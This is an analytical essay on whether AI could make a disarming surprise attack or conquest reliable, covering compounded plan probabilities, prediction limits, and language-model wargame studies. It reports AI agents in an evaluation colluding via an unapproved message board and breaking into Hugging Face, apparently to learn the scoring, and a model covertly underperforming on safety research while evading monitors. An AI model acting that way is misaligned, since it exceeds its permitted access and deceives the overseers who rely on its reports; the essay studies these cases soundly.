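A plan with six independent steps, each 90 percent likely to succeed, has about a 53 percent chance of succeeding. To raise that to 90 percent, each step would have to be more than 98 percent likely to succeed.

The steps are not independent, and the table shows how much that could matter. The lowest figures apply if no two steps ever fail in the same attack, and the highest if the steps always succeed or fail together.

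| Chance of success for each step | Lowest possible overall chance | If independent | Highest possible overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 26% | 80% |
| 90% | 40% | 53% | 90% |
| 95% | 70% | 74% | 95% |
| 99% | 94% | 94% | 99% |

The plan's chance of success is probably higher than the figure for independent steps, since every step would rely on the same AI. For example, there might be an 80 percent chance that the AI is as good as its developers think, in which case each step would work 98 percent of the time, and a 20 percent chance that it is worse, in which case each step would work 58 percent of the time. Each step would still have a 90 percent chance on average, but the whole plan would succeed about 72 percent of the time. Other links between steps lower the overall chance. Killing the enemy's leaders, for instance, helps the opening blow but may leave nobody able to order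 a surrender.

Sceptics who multiply the probabilities of each step can also underestimate the attack's chance of success if they ignore how one step changes the odds of the next. An invasion fleet might have a 30 percent chance of crossing a strait against an alert defender and an 85 percent chance against one whose command network has collapsed. If a cyberattack on that network comes first, sceptics should multiply the chance that it works by 85 percent, not 30.

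But if all six estimates depend on the quality of one AI, a single error about that quality can make them all wrong. If the AI really has a 40 percent chance of being as good as its developers think, instead of 80 percent, the plan's chance of success falls from 72 percent to 38 percent.

### An attack that nobody can test

Fearon, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, doubts that even AGI could estimate the odds that a disarming strike would succeed. Such a strike happens once, against one particular enemy, with no full test beforehand, whereas the people who run a national air traffic system can learn from thousands of flights a day. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people have to perform correctly, and replacing the people with machines adds more hardware and software that can fail. Fearon accepts that an attacker might tolerate some minor equipment failures, but he cannot see how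 anyone could reliably calculate the odds for the whole operation.

A simple calculation supports him. If an attack depends on 1,000 separate tasks and each works 99.99 percent of the time, all of them work about 90 percent of the time. If each works 99.9 percent of the time, that falls to 37 percent. To be 95 percent confident that a task fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, an engineer would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. Engineers can test a piece of software that many times, but no navy can practise sinking an enemy's missile submarines 30,000 times. Spare weapons make individual failures less serious, but they help much less if all the weapons share a fault.

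The attacker also has to allow for errors in its calculations. Suppose its AI finds no risk of nuclear retaliation, but there is a 5 percent chance that the AI has misunderstood something important, in which case the risk is 50 percent. The real risk is then 2.5 percent, which is too high for a leader who will accept at most 1 percent. That leader would need to be at least 98 percent sure that the AI had understood the problem.

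People sometimes succeed at things they could not fully test. American scientists never tested the complete uranium bomb before it was dropped on Hiroshima, and it worked. But they understood the physics well, and nobody was trying to make the bomb fail, as a defender would try to make an attack fail. Fearon's argument is also weaker when the target has no nuclear weapons. If the attacker would accept an 80 percent chance of success, a rough estimate may be enough.

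### The limits of prediction

Fearon also cites a 2025 RAND working paper by Edward Geist and Alvin Moon, *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do*, which discusses the limits that physics and computational complexity place on any machine. One limit is imperfect information, because in many complicated systems small errors in what a forecaster knows quickly grow into large errors in the forecast. If an error doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately makes the forecast useful for only about ten more days. In September 2025, Fearon asked whether AGI could predict if it would be raining in Beijing on 5 May 2026. He thinks it could not, and that it would be just as unable to predict whether a war between the United States and China would become nuclear.

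Geist's argument about decoys rests on another limit, computation. If a defender has 100 shelters and each may hold a real launcher or a dummy, there are about 10³⁰ possible arrangements. A computer that checked a billion billion of them every second would need about 40,000 years to check them all. A better method might not have to check each one, but faster computers alone would not solve the problem.

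An attacker may not need to predict events in detail, however. A good chess program cannot predict which moves a human opponent will make, but its owner can still be nearly certain that it will win. A superintelligence might likewise expect to win a war without knowing how. But the owner's confidence rests on a huge number of past games under the same rules, whereas in war the defender can bring in an ally or use a weapon the attacker has never seen. Fearon accepts that AGI might improve military simulations, but he thinks it would be very hard to tell better forecasts from misleading ones because there would be no real results to compare them with.

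### What simulation and spying could add

Simulations are most useful for physical questions. A French exercise in 1938 predicted to within three hours how long the Germans would take to reach the Meuse two years later, but it could not have shown that a false report of tanks would make much of a French division flee. An AI that had read a general's messages for years might guess how that general would react to surprise, but it would have few examples of how the general behaved in war.

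Secret access to the defender's networks could reduce uncertainty much more. The attacker could see which brigades were short of fuel and which submarines were in port. It could even cause a small fault in a radar, make it look like an accident and time the repair. But if the defender has a 5 percent chance of noticing each such test, the attacker has only a 36 percent chance of completing 20 undetected. Even after 20 successes in a row, the attacker could be 95 percent confident only that the method works at least 86 percent of the time.

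A defender who discovers the intrusion may also leave it in place and use it to supply false information. During the Second World War, British intelligence controlled practically every German spy in Britain and used some of them to mislead Germany about where the Allies would land in France. An attacker relying on one excellent source would have to consider whether the defender was using it to deceive them.

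States can also learn from smaller wars, as the United States has learned about AI-assisted targeting in Iran. But other governments watch those wars too and can change their defences before the method is used on them.

### Whether the attacker could trust its own AI

A leader who cannot check a plan has to trust the system that produced it. Two episodes in 2026 suggest that such trust would be risky.

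In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been in contact through an unapproved message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the break-in. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, compares such incidents to a guided missile that veers off course after launch.

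For a state planning a surprise attack, the greatest danger might be early discovery. If thousands of agents spent months preparing hidden access to an enemy's networks, one unauthorised break-in could reveal the whole operation. A military might isolate its agents better than OpenAI did, but it could also fail, since OpenAI had meant to isolate its agents too. The OpenAI episode is also evidence that large groups of agents can carry out a cyberattack together, which such a state would want.

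The second episode is closer to the problem of trusting a war plan. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, OpenAI reported in November that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 16 percent of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as capabilities research and about 10 percent when it was presented as safety research. The gap was associated with ethical doubts about the tasks. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

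An invasion plan would give a model with ethical doubts much more to object to. OpenAI detected the problem by comparing results on many matched tasks, but a general with one invasion plan has nothing to compare it with. A slightly wrong fuel estimate would look like an ordinary mistake. Still, the finding covers only one model and mostly coding work. A military could train a model not to have such doubts, but it would be hard to confirm that the training had worked without knowing what caused the problem. It could also ask a second AI to check the plan, which helps only if the two systems don't share faults.

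### The Chinese ship

Ordinary errors can also be dangerous, especially when they appear in a familiar format. Lillis and Cohen (2026) described one such case for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. In the spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the American military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

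According to CNN's account, as summarized in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which made it look like any other. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation.

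CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not establish what the ship was carrying. One source said the episode "almost started a war". US Central Command did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Biddle argues that the incident could have led to human extinction.

That seems too strong. In 1993, American officials wrongly accused a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After weeks of dispute, an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none, and no war followed. An armed boarding during a war would have been more dangerous, but China would still have had many ways to respond without fighting.

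The case is more useful as evidence about checking. Officials caught the error because they went back to the original intelligence on a single ship. A plan for conquest might depend on 10,000 such reports. Checking each for four hours would occupy 20 people for a year, by which time many of the reports would be out of date. CNN also found that the American military and intelligence agencies had no single standard for verifying information produced by AI. Better records alone would not solve these problems, since people can miss what is in them. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that people missed an analyst's note before the strike on the Iranian school.

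### Language models in simulated wars

In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4o mini to play a national leader and rate from 0 to 100 whether to invade. He wrote five scenarios, including one resembling Russia's plan for Ukraine and one resembling a Chinese landing on Taiwan. In each, he varied seven facts, such as the expected deaths and the chance of a quick victory, which produced 640 versions in total. He ran each version 100 times.

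The average score was about 35, and roughly a fifth of the answers were above 50. Raising the chance of victory from 30 percent or less to 70 percent or more added about 23 points, and high domestic support added about 26. International condemnation, military and civilian deaths, and economic damage each lowered the score by around 5 to 10 points. A closing window of opportunity usually made little difference. Other models gave broadly similar weight to victory and public support, but their average scores ranged from about 2 to 39, and one of them, Claude Sonnet 3.5, scored lower on willingness to invade when victory was more likely.

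Chupilkin supplied the chance of victory in this experiment, so the model had no way to check it. In a real government, officials who overstated that chance could therefore get a much more warlike answer and present it as independent advice.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) instead had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the other's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action. Occasionally the simulation replaced the chosen action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident.

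| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% | 25% | 38% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% | 0% | 75% |

Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars resulted from simulated accidents that made an already extreme choice worse. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when losing. Nuclear threats and attacks led the other side to back down only a quarter of the time.

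The forecasting errors matter most for a planned conquest. When the models underestimated an opponent's next move, they did so by an average of 135 to 179 points on Payne's escalation scale, which reaches 1,000 at all-out nuclear war. In one game, Claude was close to total victory with one turn left and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. In another case, Claude wrote that it might be giving too little weight to the risks, but still escalated to a strategic nuclear threat on the same turn.

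Payne found that the models reasoned about windows of opportunity closing in every game about a shift in power, which seems to contradict Chupilkin. But one of Claude's answers shows that the scenario included a warning that the chance might not come again. The games also rewarded winning, and no model had citizens to lose. With only 21 games, the percentages are rough.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the largest experiment, gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts. The researchers varied the wording and the country each model advised, and asked every question five times, producing about 380,000 answers. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Llama 4 and four Chinese systems. In the scenarios about escalation, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 percent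 (ERNIE) to 23 percent (GLM). Most of these recommended threats. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

When the same question about escalation was asked five times, all five answers agreed only 43 percent of the time. A leader who wanted approval for an attack could therefore keep asking until a model recommended one. If a model recommends attacking in 20 percent of its answers, asking five times gives about a 67 percent chance of at least one such recommendation. Asking many times and counting all the answers would prevent this, but would not remove a bias that affects every answer. Jensen and colleagues also cite an experiment by Touchent in which some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English.

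All these models are older than the strongest ones available in December 2026, and a military would probably use specially trained systems, so the experiments are weak evidence about what those systems would recommend. They are better evidence that a model's advice can depend on details that should not matter, and that a government would need to test for this before relying on that advice.

### How overconfidence could lead to war

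An attack that would probably fail can still happen if the attacker expects it to succeed. Suppose state A has a 30 percent chance of defeating state B but believes the chance is 80 percent, and war would cost each side 0.15 of the prize. A will not settle for less than 0.65 of the prize. B knows the real odds and will concede no more than 0.45, so they go to war. A expected to gain 0.65 after costs but gets 0.15 on average. B would find it as hard to correct A's mistake as Japan found it to correct Russia's before the war of 1904.

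AI could make such mistakes more likely by producing more plans. Suppose each plan has a 50 percent chance of success, estimates are typically off by about 20 percentage points in either direction, and the leader will attack if any plan appears to have more than an 80 percent chance. With ten plans, there is about an even chance that at least one will look good enough. With 100 plans, it is almost certain, even though the plans are no better. The most promising plan is therefore likely to be one whose chances the planners have overestimated. A separate team could reduce the problem by estimating that plan's chances from scratch.

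People may also become less critical when they use AI. Defense One (2026) describes research at the Wharton business school which found that people using language models spend less and less time checking the results, and sometimes follow the AI even when they know it is wrong. Researchers at Princeton found that chatbots' flattering style gives users false confidence. Neither finding comes from generals planning a war, who have more reason to be careful and have staff to challenge them. But a dictator's staff may be afraid to challenge him.

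AI could instead correct a leader's overconfidence because, unlike a human adviser, it has no career to protect. In 2022, planning software could have warned President Putin about fuel shortages. But the officials who chose the software and passed on its answers might have softened the warning to protect their own careers.

Dominic Johnson and colleagues reported in 2006 that players in an experimental wargame tended to overestimate how well they would do, and that the more overconfident players were more likely to attack. The players were volunteers with little at stake, so the result is better evidence of a common tendency than of how strongly it affects governments.

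Even a good simulation is of little use if the person in charge can overrule it. In May 1942 the Japanese navy rehearsed its attack on Midway, an American-held island in the Pacific. An umpire ruled that bombers based on the island had sunk two Japanese aircraft carriers. Admiral Matome Ugaki, who was directing the exercise, reduced the number of hits so that only one carrier sank, and later allowed that one back into the game. He had a point about the bombers, since the ones based at Midway missed the carriers in the real battle. But aircraft from American carriers nearby crippled all four carriers in the Japanese attacking force.
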